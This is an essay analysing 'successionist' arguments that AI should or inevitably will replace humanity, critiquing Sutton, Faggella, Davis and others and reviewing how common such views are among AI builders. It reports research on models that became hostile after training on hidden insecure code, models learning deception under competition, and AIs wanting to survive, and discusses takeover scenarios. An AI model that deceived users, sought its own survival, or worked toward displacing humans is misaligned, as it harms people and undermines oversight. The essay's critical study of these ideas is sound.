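A writer who posts as MatthewJBar complains that moral arguments about enormous future populations turn billions of living people into "a rounding error". He was criticising people who would slow AI down for the sake of future generations, but the complaint also applies to people who would replace humanity for the sake of future AIs. If living people are such a small part of the total, though, sparing them would reduce it very little. An essay in Forethought's newsletter proposes a similar compromise on a larger scale, in which present-day values govern the region of space around us and distant regions go to whatever is most valuable.

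Successors might not choose to coexist with humans, even though it would take few of their resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes an optimistic view, pointing out that the species now in danger of extinction are those that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that advanced AIs would have no use for humans and so no motive to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. But an AI that cared nothing for humans would have no reason to give up even one part in 2.2 billion. Coexistence would require at least a little benevolence, and Shiller's argument, which is about the quality of the successors' own lives, doesn't address whether they would have any.

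### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who organised the San Francisco symposium, wants more from a successor than pleasant experiences. He was already describing his "worthy successor" in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). It would have to surpass all of humanity in intelligence, capability and the power to survive, and in moral value as a result. Above all, it must be conscious and have "autopoiesis", meaning that it keeps remaking itself and gaining new powers. He calls consciousness a "flame" and thinks that keeping it alight matters more than keeping alive the creatures who carry it now. He calls what should grow and spread "potentia", which Shapiro tentatively translates as "the spark of life".

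Faggella compares humans with horseshoe crabs. If life had never evolved beyond the horseshoe crab, there would be no music, mathematics or friendship, and no crab would have known what was missing. Humans may be equally unable to imagine what later minds will value.

This is a good reason not to assume that humans are the best that life can do, but a poor reason for humans to disappear. Horseshoe crabs have been around for more than 400 million years and still come ashore to spawn, even though better minds have since evolved. Humans now harm them by catching them for bait and draining some of their blood to test vaccines for contamination. That harm comes from how humans behave, not from the mere existence of better minds.

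The astronomer Martin Rees sets a simpler condition, consciousness, in an interview with Faggella, The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of intelligent design. But consciousness alone can't be enough, since dogs are conscious and nobody proposes that we step aside for them. The successor must presumably also be much more capable than us.

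Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways in which a future being might deserve priority over a human, as a human now has priority over a frog. This challenges the common philosophical claim that humans have "full moral status", which implies that nothing could have a higher status. Even if he is right, that priority wouldn't justify replacing humans. Most people would save a human before a frog, but they don't conclude that frogs should die out to make room for humans. Shapiro similarly objects that Faggella's step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" is a non sequitur. But Shapiro goes too far in tracing Faggella's view to misanthropy, because a person can think highly of humans and still think that something better is possible.

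### Did humans evolve to build their successor?

Ginevra Lily Davis goes further than Shiller or Faggella. In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, she proposes that building superintelligence may be the meaning of human life: "man evolved to mine the silicon". She starts from Musk, who hoped in 2014 that humans were not merely the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, and by 2025 thought they increasingly appeared to be. Davis asks whether that would be so bad, and compares it to immigrants who came through Ellis Island and gave up their old cultures for the sake of children whose lives they could not foresee.

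Her argument depends on a notion of purpose that needs no designer. A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, because that is why such beaks exist and what finches do with them. In Davis's account, carbon forms bonds that are stable at room temperature but weak enough for lightning or sunlight to break, so carbon compounds could form countless combinations until some began to copy themselves. Silicon is better for computers, but billions of transistors will never arrange themselves. Intelligence therefore had to begin in carbon, and carbon-based minds had to build the silicon ones. Digital minds could then copy themselves, test changes on the copies and keep whatever worked, which no human brain can do.

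Davis recognizes that having a purpose does not always give life meaning. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food, which would give human life a purpose that nobody would embrace. So she also requires a meaning of life to be cosmic in scale, connected with ordinary lives, and good. Superintelligence is cosmic in scale, and she argues that it is connected with ordinary lives because today's AIs learn from the writing of nearly everyone who has ever posted on the internet, as well as from the great books.

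The comparison with the finch fails. Finches have curved beaks because earlier finches with curved beaks cracked more nuts and left more young. No human ancestor left more children by building a superintelligence, so natural selection can't have shaped people for that task. Davis writes playfully of an "evolution fairy" who wants digital minds and plans ahead for them, but without the fairy, superintelligence is just something humans might happen to make. She also suggests that our greatest effect on the universe would be our purpose. By that standard, if humans had destroyed most life on Earth in a nuclear war in 1983, that would have been their purpose.

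Davis calls the third requirement, that the successor be good, "most tenuous". She argues that if nothing really matters, an AI that turned the universe into paperclips would destroy nothing of value. If something does matter, then in her view its value is part of the universe, and a silicon mind should be able to find it at least as well as a human. But an AI might discover what is good and not care, just as a swindler can know what honesty requires and ignore it. Davis also leaves out the possibility that things matter because somebody cares about them. A child's pain matters to the child and her parents even if nothing else in the universe makes it matter.

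### "Which side are you on?"

Every argument of this kind needs a standard by which artificial beings or posthumans would be better than humans. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, says that being better is the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman, and questions whether the argument succeeds. The philosopher Bernard Williams had objected to the search for a neutral standard in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He argued that humans are important to us, which is an ordinary and sufficient reason for us to care what happens to them, and that they don't have to be important to the cosmos because nothing is.

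Williams imagined aliens who are wise, fair and well-meaning, and who conclude after careful thought that the universe would be better off without humans. Some people might feel bound to agree with them. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, defends the same loyalty in more personal terms. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She still objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not have her relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their places, and she sees no reason to treat the species differently.

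Successionists reply that racists argue the same way. Shiller lists attachment to one's species, along with attachment to one's sex, subculture or race, as a well-known source of bias. A preference isn't right just because it is innate, since people also seem to have an innate urge to hurt their rivals. Williams answered that "he's a human being" works as a reason for helping somebody, while racists seldom rely on "he's white" alone and usually invent a story about intelligence or character. This answer is not very convincing, because plenty of people have been content to rely on race alone.

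It is better to judge a preference for one's own kind by what it is used to excuse. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not steal food from the neighbours' children. Panickssery expects other people to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, but she doesn't ask them to prefer hers. In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks whether it would have been racist for a Native American to hope that English colonists would not wipe out the Native Americans. It obviously would not have been, because wanting your own people to survive is different from wanting to rule or destroy another people. By the same reasoning, if AIs were conscious, humans would be entitled to refuse extinction but not to keep the AIs in misery.

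Panickssery accepts that humans may slowly improve, as apes became humans, if each generation comes from the last and approves of the next. She rejects outcomes more like one in which apes raise llamas for meat, the llamas become clever and virtuous, and they peacefully sterilise the apes and take over. Shiller's proposal falls between these cases. If parents freely chose artificial children over many generations, each generation would approve of the next, and Panickssery's remaining objection would be that the children were not really descendants. Davis would say that minds made from human writing are descendants. Someone who has adopted a child may also doubt that biology settles the matter, although adoption doesn't end the species as Shiller's proposal would.

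### The traits Alexander would want

Alexander is more willing than Panickssery to accept a successor, but he would want it to be conscious and to consist of distinct individuals. He is not sure that a great many copies of one AI working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He also hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some science would come with almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximizer needs physics, but art might not. If humans make art largely to impress one another, an AI without rivals or friends might have no reason to make any, and music may be an accident of how the human brain works.

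A successionist might call this list parochial, since a greater mind need not share our hobbies. Alexander partly allows for this. In his optimistic future, AI art means no more to humans than James Joyce's *Ulysses* would mean to a caveman, and he asks only that it still be art. The list is still useful because it shows how a more intelligent AI could fail to be a better successor. It might outperform every human scientist and still be a single unconscious process that enjoys nothing.

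Even an AI with all these traits would not satisfy him if it took over by force. He thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property come first, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us forcibly. He adds that making a successor we could be proud of would take the same kind of work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate.

### People who have not agreed to it

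Shiller's ban on force protects living people from violence, but it leaves open who could agree to end humanity. A couple who decide not to have children can't also decide that their neighbours will have no grandchildren. If everyone remains free to have natural children, as Shiller allows, humanity will die out only if practically everyone chooses not to, since a single village could keep the species going. His argument is best read as an appeal to individuals. It gives no authority to a government, and still less to a company that built a superintelligence expecting it to displace people who had never been asked.

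He could answer that no generation asks its ancestors for permission. Medieval peasants did not agree to the modern world, and many of them would have hated it. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to control the distant future, but a successor would displace people alive now or their children, who can say for themselves whether they agree.

Extinction could also harm the last generations. Shiller thinks they could live comfortably, but the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew that nobody would come after them. Few people would start a fifty-year search for a cancer cure in a world with no future patients. Artificial successors might carry on some human projects, such as mathematics, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer. If Scheffler is right, the harm to living people is greater than Shiller supposes, and Shiller's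 principle applies only when that harm is small.

### Would the successors be conscious?

If AIs have no experiences, replacing humans with them would produce no welfare. Shiller's case for conscious AI starts from the observation that artificial parts can increasingly do what neurons do. If neurons control behaviour and we can copy their functions, we should be able to build creatures that behave as we do, and we would be under pressure to believe that they also feel as we do.

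The neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes this. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough to produce it. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Gardels (2026) explains in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* that Seth is a materialist, so he is not appealing to a soul that machines lack. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) are less certain, and write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that we don't know what consciousness is, which entities have it or how to test for it. Asking the AI won't help much, because a system trained on human writing can talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any.

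Shiller calls doubt about AI consciousness reasonable but warns opponents of replacement not to rely on it. Someone who rejects replacement only because AIs might not be conscious would have to accept it if scientists showed that they are.

Until then, the doubt is a strong reason to favour coexistence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AIs feel nothing. The expected welfare of AIs alone in the example above then falls to 1.98 trillion units. Keeping humans on Earth would lower that figure by only 800 units, and it would remove a 10 per cent chance of a universe in which nobody feels anything. Even a successionist who is nearly certain that machines would be conscious ought to accept so small a loss to remove that risk.

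### Must a worthy successor be kind?

Shiller admires good lives. He imagines artificial creatures who are "deeply caring, loyal, respectful", listing these traits among the virtues that designers could give them, but he never makes kindness to humans a condition of replacement. His protections for humans are rules about how humans should carry out the change. Faggella values consciousness and the endless growth of new powers, and the second is much closer to power for its own sake. A mind could have both of these traits and still treat humans badly.

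Davis wants the successor to be good, and she trusts a greater intelligence to work out what goodness is. She accepts that we may be unable to understand the answer, just as the ants that died when New York was built could not understand what was being built. But the ants would have had good reason to object, however splendid the city turned out to be.

Some people are trying to persuade future AIs to be kind. In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) gives them reasons to preserve humanity and the planet's living things, and tries to avoid assuming that humans matter most. Of the writers who would consider giving the future to AIs, Alexander comes closest to requiring that humans be treated decently, and he is not a committed successionist. Shiller, Faggella and Davis treat it as something to hope for.

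## Does winning show that the winner is good?

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is among the most eminent scientists to argue for AI succession. Shiller's case for succession depends on how good the successors' lives would be, whereas Sutton thinks that more intelligent beings will gain power in any case and encourages people to be proud of making them.

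In a 2026 exchange with Sigal Samuel, he said that the winner "should be whoever wins". On its own, this sounds like "might makes right", but his talks and interviews are gentler and harder to classify.

### Sutton's argument

He set out his reasoning in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
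2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. He adds that it could turn out well or badly.

"Inevitable" is too strong. Somebody who gave each of the four steps a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together a 66 per cent chance. The first step is true, but countries that agree on little else still managed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth depends on how large the difference in intelligence is. The cleverest people seldom rule other humans, but intelligence matters much more between species. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, yet they now survive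 largely where humans let them.

Sutton also gives a history of the universe in which dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Plants and animals are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents likewise produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. A designer understands the product and can change it deliberately. Sutton expects designed minds to design further minds.

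AI companies are not building minds of that kind. According to Huxiu's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI is more grown than designed and that large-scale training surprises even its creators. He added that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep expanding at full speed for long. So companies may reach Sutton's third step without taking his second.

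Sutton could reply that today's language models are a detour. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he credits them with about a quarter of intelligence. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has left the company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. But he wants this AI to keep learning from its own experience and to form its own concepts, because "no one can say what the right abstractions are". Its makers would design its learning method but little of what it learned. It would be at least as "grown" as the models Pachocki describes, and it would keep changing after they tested it.

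### The child and the button

Sutton says that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. In 2025 he asked David A. Price whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He told Price that nothing about humanity was "sacred" and that we might not always be the most interesting part of the universe. If we really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he said, "I think it would be OK". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises Price's *Wall Street Journal* essay.

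This last remark depends on the idea that one universe can be better than another regardless of who wins control of it, but Sutton does not explain what would make it better.

Parents have no such button, but they hardly need one, because a child grows up slowly among millions of people of roughly equal strength, and the police can stop an adult who turns violent. Parents also spend years teaching their children to behave. Patel similarly said that he would not choose his children's careers, but would want them to have good values in case they ever held power. He did not find kinship reassuring in itself, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to a generation of them.

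Sutton answered by asking, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" He accepted that people might teach general principles, and he said it was very important that change be voluntary and not imposed on anyone. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one's own way. That is a fair complaint about someone with a plan for the whole galaxy, but it is less fair to people who only want not to be killed or ruled.

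### His case for cooperation

Sutton called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" in a Singapore lecture described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He argued that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, and that central authorities are likely to abuse that control. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) makes the same comparison between the politics of AI and the politics of people. He favours "decentralised cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals and benefit one another. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports him admitting that humans often "suck" at such cooperation.

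Sutton had already applied the idea to AI's legal and social position. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 session where Sutton proposed treating some AIs more like citizens than tools. He excluded systems such as self-driving cars, and said it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves. He saw no need for AIs to share all our goals, since citizens with different goals manage to live together. He agreed with another speaker, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, that the aim should be to avoid dominance. When the Sequoia interviewers asked in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant, Sutton said, "I don't think that's true at all."

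"Whoever wins" may be a milder claim than it seems. Tennis fans would say that the champion should be whoever wins, meaning that the organisers should not pick the champion beforehand. They can accept any result because the rules reward good tennis and the losers go home unharmed. People don't say the same about burglary, which has no such rules and harms its victims.

If Sutton means it in the tennis fan's sense, he needs rules, and he has suggested that change should be voluntary and that nobody should dominate. Under those rules, an AI that seized power by force should not have won. Somebody also has to enforce the rules against the most intelligent agents, who will hold most of the power according to the fourth step of his own argument. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he said that power naturally flows to the most intelligent and that flourishing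 comes from cooperation. He needs some reason to think that this flow of power will not put an end to that flourishing.

### Do cleverer minds have better values?

Someone could argue that winning does show goodness, because a mind clever enough to win would also be clever enough to be good. This is moral convergence, the idea that sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the same, better values. In its usual form, it requires that moral truths exist, that intelligence can discover them, and that a mind that discovers them is moved to act on them. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is the contrary claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

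The philosopher Peter Singer has given one of the better arguments for convergence. People who live together have to justify what they do, and "because it suits me" persuades nobody else. So they look for reasons that others can accept, and then find it hard to explain why a stranger's pain should count for less than their own. Opponents of slavery argued along these lines and eventually won. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021), working with the philosopher Clément Vidal, extends this hope to the whole universe, suggesting that ethics and empathy may grow naturally out of networked intelligence.

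But many intelligent people have reasoned well about how to do terrible things. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Singer's argument also works best among beings who need one another's agreement. A superintelligence might be able to justify itself to humans but not need their agreement.

Sutton's own field, reinforcement learning, illustrates the orthogonality thesis, because the programmer chooses what to reward. If a chess program earns one point for winning and loses one for being checkmated, it learns to win. If the programmer swaps the two signs, the same program with the same computing power becomes very good at getting itself checkmated, since nothing in the learning process tests whether the goal is sensible.

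Intelligent agents do tend to share an interest in staying in operation, because an agent that someone has switched off can't achieve much. In *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks*, Jin and Qian (2025) quote Hinton, another Turing Award winner, as saying that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. This is close to Sutton's fourth step, but Hinton means it as a warning. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao, who interviewed Hinton, reports that he proposes giving AIs something like a mother's instincts as a remedy. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but she lets its crying direct what she does because evolution made her care. A more intelligent woman without that feeling would not acquire it by reasoning.

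An experiment on language models gives some support to each side. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The trained model then gave malign answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included an innocent reason for wanting flawed code, such as a class on computer security.

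This is a problem for convergence, because a little training made a helpful model hostile and its intelligence did not prevent it. Yet the bad traits appeared together, as if the model had learned from human writing what a bad character is like and adopted all of it. Good traits might appear together too. In that case an AI could be good, which is encouraging, but its goodness would come from the human decency it had absorbed and not from its intelligence.

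According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI's intelligence is no evidence that it is kind. This does not mean that AIs will be cruel, but someone who admires an AI for its kindness has to look at how it behaves.

### Would rivals keep one another honest?

Sutton puts more trust in having many AIs. He told Sequoia's interviewers that there would be many minds of a single design. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, added that two equally complex systems could not fully model each other, so no single system could learn everything. If none of them can do without the rest, each has a reason to be useful and to keep its promises. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a similar case for competition, and adds that centralised systems cope badly when someone corrupts the top of the hierarchy. This is a serious point, because one bad superintelligence among a thousand does less harm than one in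 charge of everything.

Game theory shows when this works. Suppose that an AI and a human deal with each other repeatedly. The AI gets 3 points each time both cooperate. If it cheats, it gets 5 points once, and the human then refuses to deal with it ever again, which leaves it with *P* points a round. Cooperating pays if the chance of another round is at least

(5 − 3) / (5 − *P*).

If the AI gets only 1 point a round without the human, a 50 per cent chance of meeting again is enough to keep it from cheating. If it gets 2.9 points without the human, the chance must be at least 95 per cent. If it gets more than 3, it does better by cheating, however likely they are to meet again. The human is protected only while the AI needs something that humans provide.

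If an AI cheated a human, other AIs could punish it, but they would need a reason to. Rivalry alone may not give them one. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers restrained one another by agreeing on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African state was represented, and the rivalry did not protect the people whose land the Europeans took.

Agüera y Arcas thinks such fears misread history. At the 2023 session he said that there were "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. One instance is Steller's sea cow, a large, slow relative of the manatee that European explorers first described in 1741 and hunters had wiped out by about 1768. His argument about usefulness is stronger. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) expects human thought to find a new role alongside AI, much as ancient microbes found new niches, some of them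 inside other cells. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They have been enormously successful, but human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes and can no longer live outside the cell, so they have survived without remaining independent.

*Alignment and succession* observes that people could also lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights. Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries did the work more cheaply and owners bred fewer horses. People, unlike horses, can own shares and vote, and these rights might protect them for a long time, but that protection would come from law rather than from competition.

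Competition may even make AIs worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 study, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models that learned to sell 6.3 per cent more also used 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and those that gained 4.9 per cent more votes spread 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The models were rewarded for pleasing an audience and learned that deceiving it helped, even when they were instructed to be truthful. Real customers might catch more of the lies than simulated ones, and a seller who needs repeat business has more to lose from being caught.

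Sutton partly accepts this. In Singapore he said that people who grow up where cooperation is not rational will not cooperate, so we should change the world that AIs live in instead of changing the AIs. This is sensible advice, but in giving it he concedes that cooperation depends on the setting. To make it always rational for AIs to cooperate with much weaker humans, we would need courts, inspectors and some means of making powerful AIs obey them, and these look much like the controls he tells people to resist.

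### Would minds without experience lose?

Another fear is that the winner might have no inner life. The e/acc notes dismiss this fear in one sentence, on the grounds that "zombie" forms of higher intelligence will be at a disadvantage against conscious ones.

This fits badly with the notes' other claim, that enough intelligence brings consciousness with it. If that is true, highly intelligent zombies can't exist, so there are none to outcompete. If they can exist, their disadvantage must lie in what they do or how much energy they use. Competition can't favour a mind for its experiences if another mind without them does the same work for the same energy.

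The best support comes from animals. Consciousness evolved, or at least survived, in creatures that could not waste much, so it probably does something for them. People with blindsight, who have damage to the part of the brain that processes vision, can often point to an object that they say they cannot see, but they rarely reach for one unprompted. So conscious sight seems to help humans use information without being prompted.

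A machine may be able to do what conscious beings do without having experiences. Aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds need. Chess engines beat every human player, and hardly anybody thinks they enjoy winning. Buyers of AI services pay for the work, so if experience used extra electricity, the market would favour machines without it. Simple organisms also often defeat conscious ones, as when the bacterium that caused the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people.

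Without a test for consciousness, nobody can yet settle the matter by studying AI systems. But researchers have found reason to worry about capable AIs whether or not they feel anything. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) discusses situational awareness, a system's apparent grasp of what it is and of its circumstances. He says that whether such systems are really sentient is "not load-bearing at all" for his concern. He is frightened because something complicated is happening inside them that their makers can neither fully explain nor predict.

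Even if the e/acc notes were right, they would have shown only that the winner had experiences. Every torturer in history was conscious.

### Russell and Orwell on the worship of power

Bertrand Russell's 1903 essay "A Free Man's Worship" is about how to live in a universe indifferent to us. He describes people who respect nothing more than power and bow to their gods without asking whether the gods deserve it. He calls this "the cringing submission of the slave", and finds the same attitude in contemporaries who based their morality on the struggle for survival. As people become more thoughtful, he says, they want what they worship to be good as well. Many then persuade themselves that the world is secretly good already, and so believe in a "mystic unity of what is and what should be".

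That second stage describes the three arguments above fairly well. In each, people admire a power that they expect to win anyway, and they look for a reason to believe that it will also be wise, useful or conscious. Russell instead separates obedience from approval. We may have to obey a stronger force, but we need not let it decide what we judge to be good. So a person could accept all four of Sutton's steps and still think the result a disaster.

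Russell was writing about blind matter, though, and resignation is premature with AI because people build it, whereas they have no say over the laws of physics. Unlike matter, an AI might also be kind, which favours the successionists, since somebody who admired it for its kindness would not be cringing.

In a 1946 essay, George Orwell criticized James Burnham for predicting that whoever was winning would keep winning. Burnham had argued in *The Managerial Revolution* that executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers were replacing the capitalists as the ruling class. He expected a German victory while Germany was winning the war, and when the Soviet Union was advancing, he expected it to dominate Europe and Asia. To people who worship power, Orwell wrote, "Whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible." Orwell also found it curious that Burnham talked so much about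 the struggle for power but never asked why people want it.

The first charge does not fit Sutton. He worked on reinforcement learning when AI was out of fashion, and he now bets against language models, which are currently winning. People who predicted that the trend in AI would continue have also not done badly so far. Huxiu cites figures from the research group METR showing that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every six months. Orwell's second point is a stronger objection, because Sutton argues in his fourth step that the most intelligent agents will gain power but does not say what they will want it for.

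Orwell took comfort in thinking that slave empires don't last. Dictators make enormous mistakes, as Hitler did when he invaded Russia, because nobody around them can object. They also depend on people who may stop obeying. An AI that made fewer mistakes and needed no human soldiers or workers could last much longer. If it were cruel, people could not count on outlasting it.

### The same power, without the kindness

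One way to find out what somebody admires in an AI is to ask whether they would still admire it if it were equally powerful but had no kindness, or no experiences. Few of these people have answered that question directly. Teslo found that many in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, which covers kindness but leaves open whether the AI must have experiences. In the table, "stated" means the person has given the answer or made it a condition, and "inferred" means it follows from other things they have said. "Cruel" means cruel to humans.

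| Position | Would they welcome it if it were cruel? | Would they welcome it if it were not conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Unclear: "whoever wins" suggests yes, and his wish for voluntary change suggests no (inferred) | Probably, since his four steps mention only intelligence (inferred) |
| Verdon and bayeslord, founders of e/acc | Yes, if it captured as much energy (inferred) | Unclear: they say that such a mind would lose (stated), but not what they would think if it won |
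| Andreessen and others who want AI for the abundance it brings | No (inferred) | Yes, as a tool (inferred) |
| Shiller | Not if it replaced humans by force (stated); otherwise unclear | No, because his case depends on the AIs' own good lives (inferred) |
| Faggella | Possibly, since kindness is not among his main criteria (inferred) | No (stated) |
| Davis | No, if cruelty is bad (stated: the successor must be good), but she would let the AI work out what is good | Unclear (inferred) |
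| Alexander | No, if it took over by force (stated) | No (stated) |
| Bentham's Bulldog, for handover | No, because the AI must be aligned (stated) | Probably, since his conditions concern how it behaves (inferred) |

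## How common are these views among people who build AI, and why do they spread?

Nobody knows how many of the people who build AI are successionists. The evidence consists of some journalism, a few public statements and one researcher's guess. It shows that there are some, and that at least one works at a major AI company. Most observers think they are a small minority. Supporters of e/acc are easier to find because many of them declare their support publicly, but nobody has counted them either.

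### What reporters have seen

In October 2025 David A. Price published an essay in the *Wall Street Journal* about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". He used to divide AI leaders into optimists, who thought alignment would be no problem, and "doomers", who wanted a time-out. Then he came across a third group, who expected AI to surpass humanity and asked what the big deal was. In Landymore's summary, Price's examples are Sutton, Page and Faggella. None of the three is good evidence about the staff of AI companies. Sutton does not run a big technology firm or design its models, Page is a former chief executive whose views Price takes from a book by Max Tegmark, and Faggella promotes the idea for its own sake.

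Price's most useful source is Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley. Lanier told him that some AI researchers think the public has "a reprehensible mind virus" that makes people favour humans over AI. This is hearsay about unnamed people, but Lanier also said that only a small number believe it, which a critic trying to alarm readers would have had no reason to add. He worries about them because they hold very influential positions.

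Samuel's reporting for Vox is better evidence, because she went to the New York symposium and talked to the people there. A researcher from a major AI company told her it would be fine if no humans survived, so the view does exist inside the industry. We can't infer from the symposium how common it is, because an event about worthy successors attracts people who like the idea.

*Alignment and succession*, which opposes the successionists, says that they "still seem few in number" but are gaining influence. One reader replied that they cared no more about humans living 10,000 years from now than about a civilisation of posthuman AIs, since neither is likely to share today's values. People can evidently become successionists because they care little about the distant future of their own species, without greatly admiring machines.

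### Musk and the bootloader

Musk himself posted about spreading superintelligence to the stars on October 5, 2026. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, whose reaction Torres reproduces, thought the post made Musk's "endgame" clear. Dean Ball wrote a few days later that Musk had claimed people were building "a successor species", but those words do not appear in the post, and Ball works for OpenAI, which Musk has sued. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk recast an old warning but is still concerned about AI safety.

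The context favours the milder reading. President Trump had signed an order in late September renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Pearl (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* that Musk adopted the term on October 4 and agreed to rename one of his companies to match. A fan then pointed out that Musk had been "calling it SI in 2014". In his post, Musk was replying to the fan and alluding to his worried tweet about the bootloader from that year. So he may have meant only that if humans turn out to be a bootloader, filling the stars with superintelligence would count as doing the job well.

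Still, the outcome Musk feared in 2014 had become one that could count as success. He did not say whether humans would still be around to enjoy it, so both readings are guesses on that point. The post had 5.6 million views and about 20,000 likes, but likes on a Musk post don't show what AI engineers believe.

### Where does "5 to 10 per cent" come from?

People who worry about successionism sometimes say that 5 to 10 per cent of AI researchers would accept the replacement of humanity. The earliest estimate with a stated basis seems to come from *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works with the University of California, Berkeley, also gave successionism its name. He thinks that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service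 of other goals.

He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. These colleagues are not a random sample, so successionists could be overrepresented among them. Suppose that a field of 10,000 people contains 300 successionists, or 3 per cent. If Critch talks about extinction with 3 per cent of the successionists and 1 per cent of everybody else, he will talk to 9 successionists and 97 others, so 8.5 per cent of his sample will be successionists. Successionists could also be underrepresented, since some would rather not confide in someone who is trying to prevent extinction.

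Critch's definition matters too. He counts people who foresee that AIs will cause human extinction within our lifetimes and who accept it. This leaves out someone like Shiller, who imagines a gentle replacement over generations. But it includes people who have no admiration for AI at all. Critch lists six attitudes that can lead to successionism:

- putting one's own goals, or one's tribe's, ahead of humanity
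- fixing on a short-term goal and ignoring what follows
- thinking that humanity is evil and deserves to go
- being willing to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future
- loving an AI companion
- regarding AIs as humanity's children

Selfish and short-sighted people tolerate an AI getting the future without thinking it deserves to, much as a tobacco executive tolerates lung cancer. Only the last two attitudes involve much affection for an AI successor.

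Critch thinks that even a small minority could be dangerous, because people with these different motives can work together without revealing them to one another. He expects 1 to 10 per cent of humans to tolerate an economy that increasingly serves machines, with more mining, construction and freight and less farming and health care. He also expects these people to gain power as that economy grows. His forecast assumes that the other 90 per cent or more will fail to stop them.

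### What the surveys asked

No large survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. In October 2023 Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

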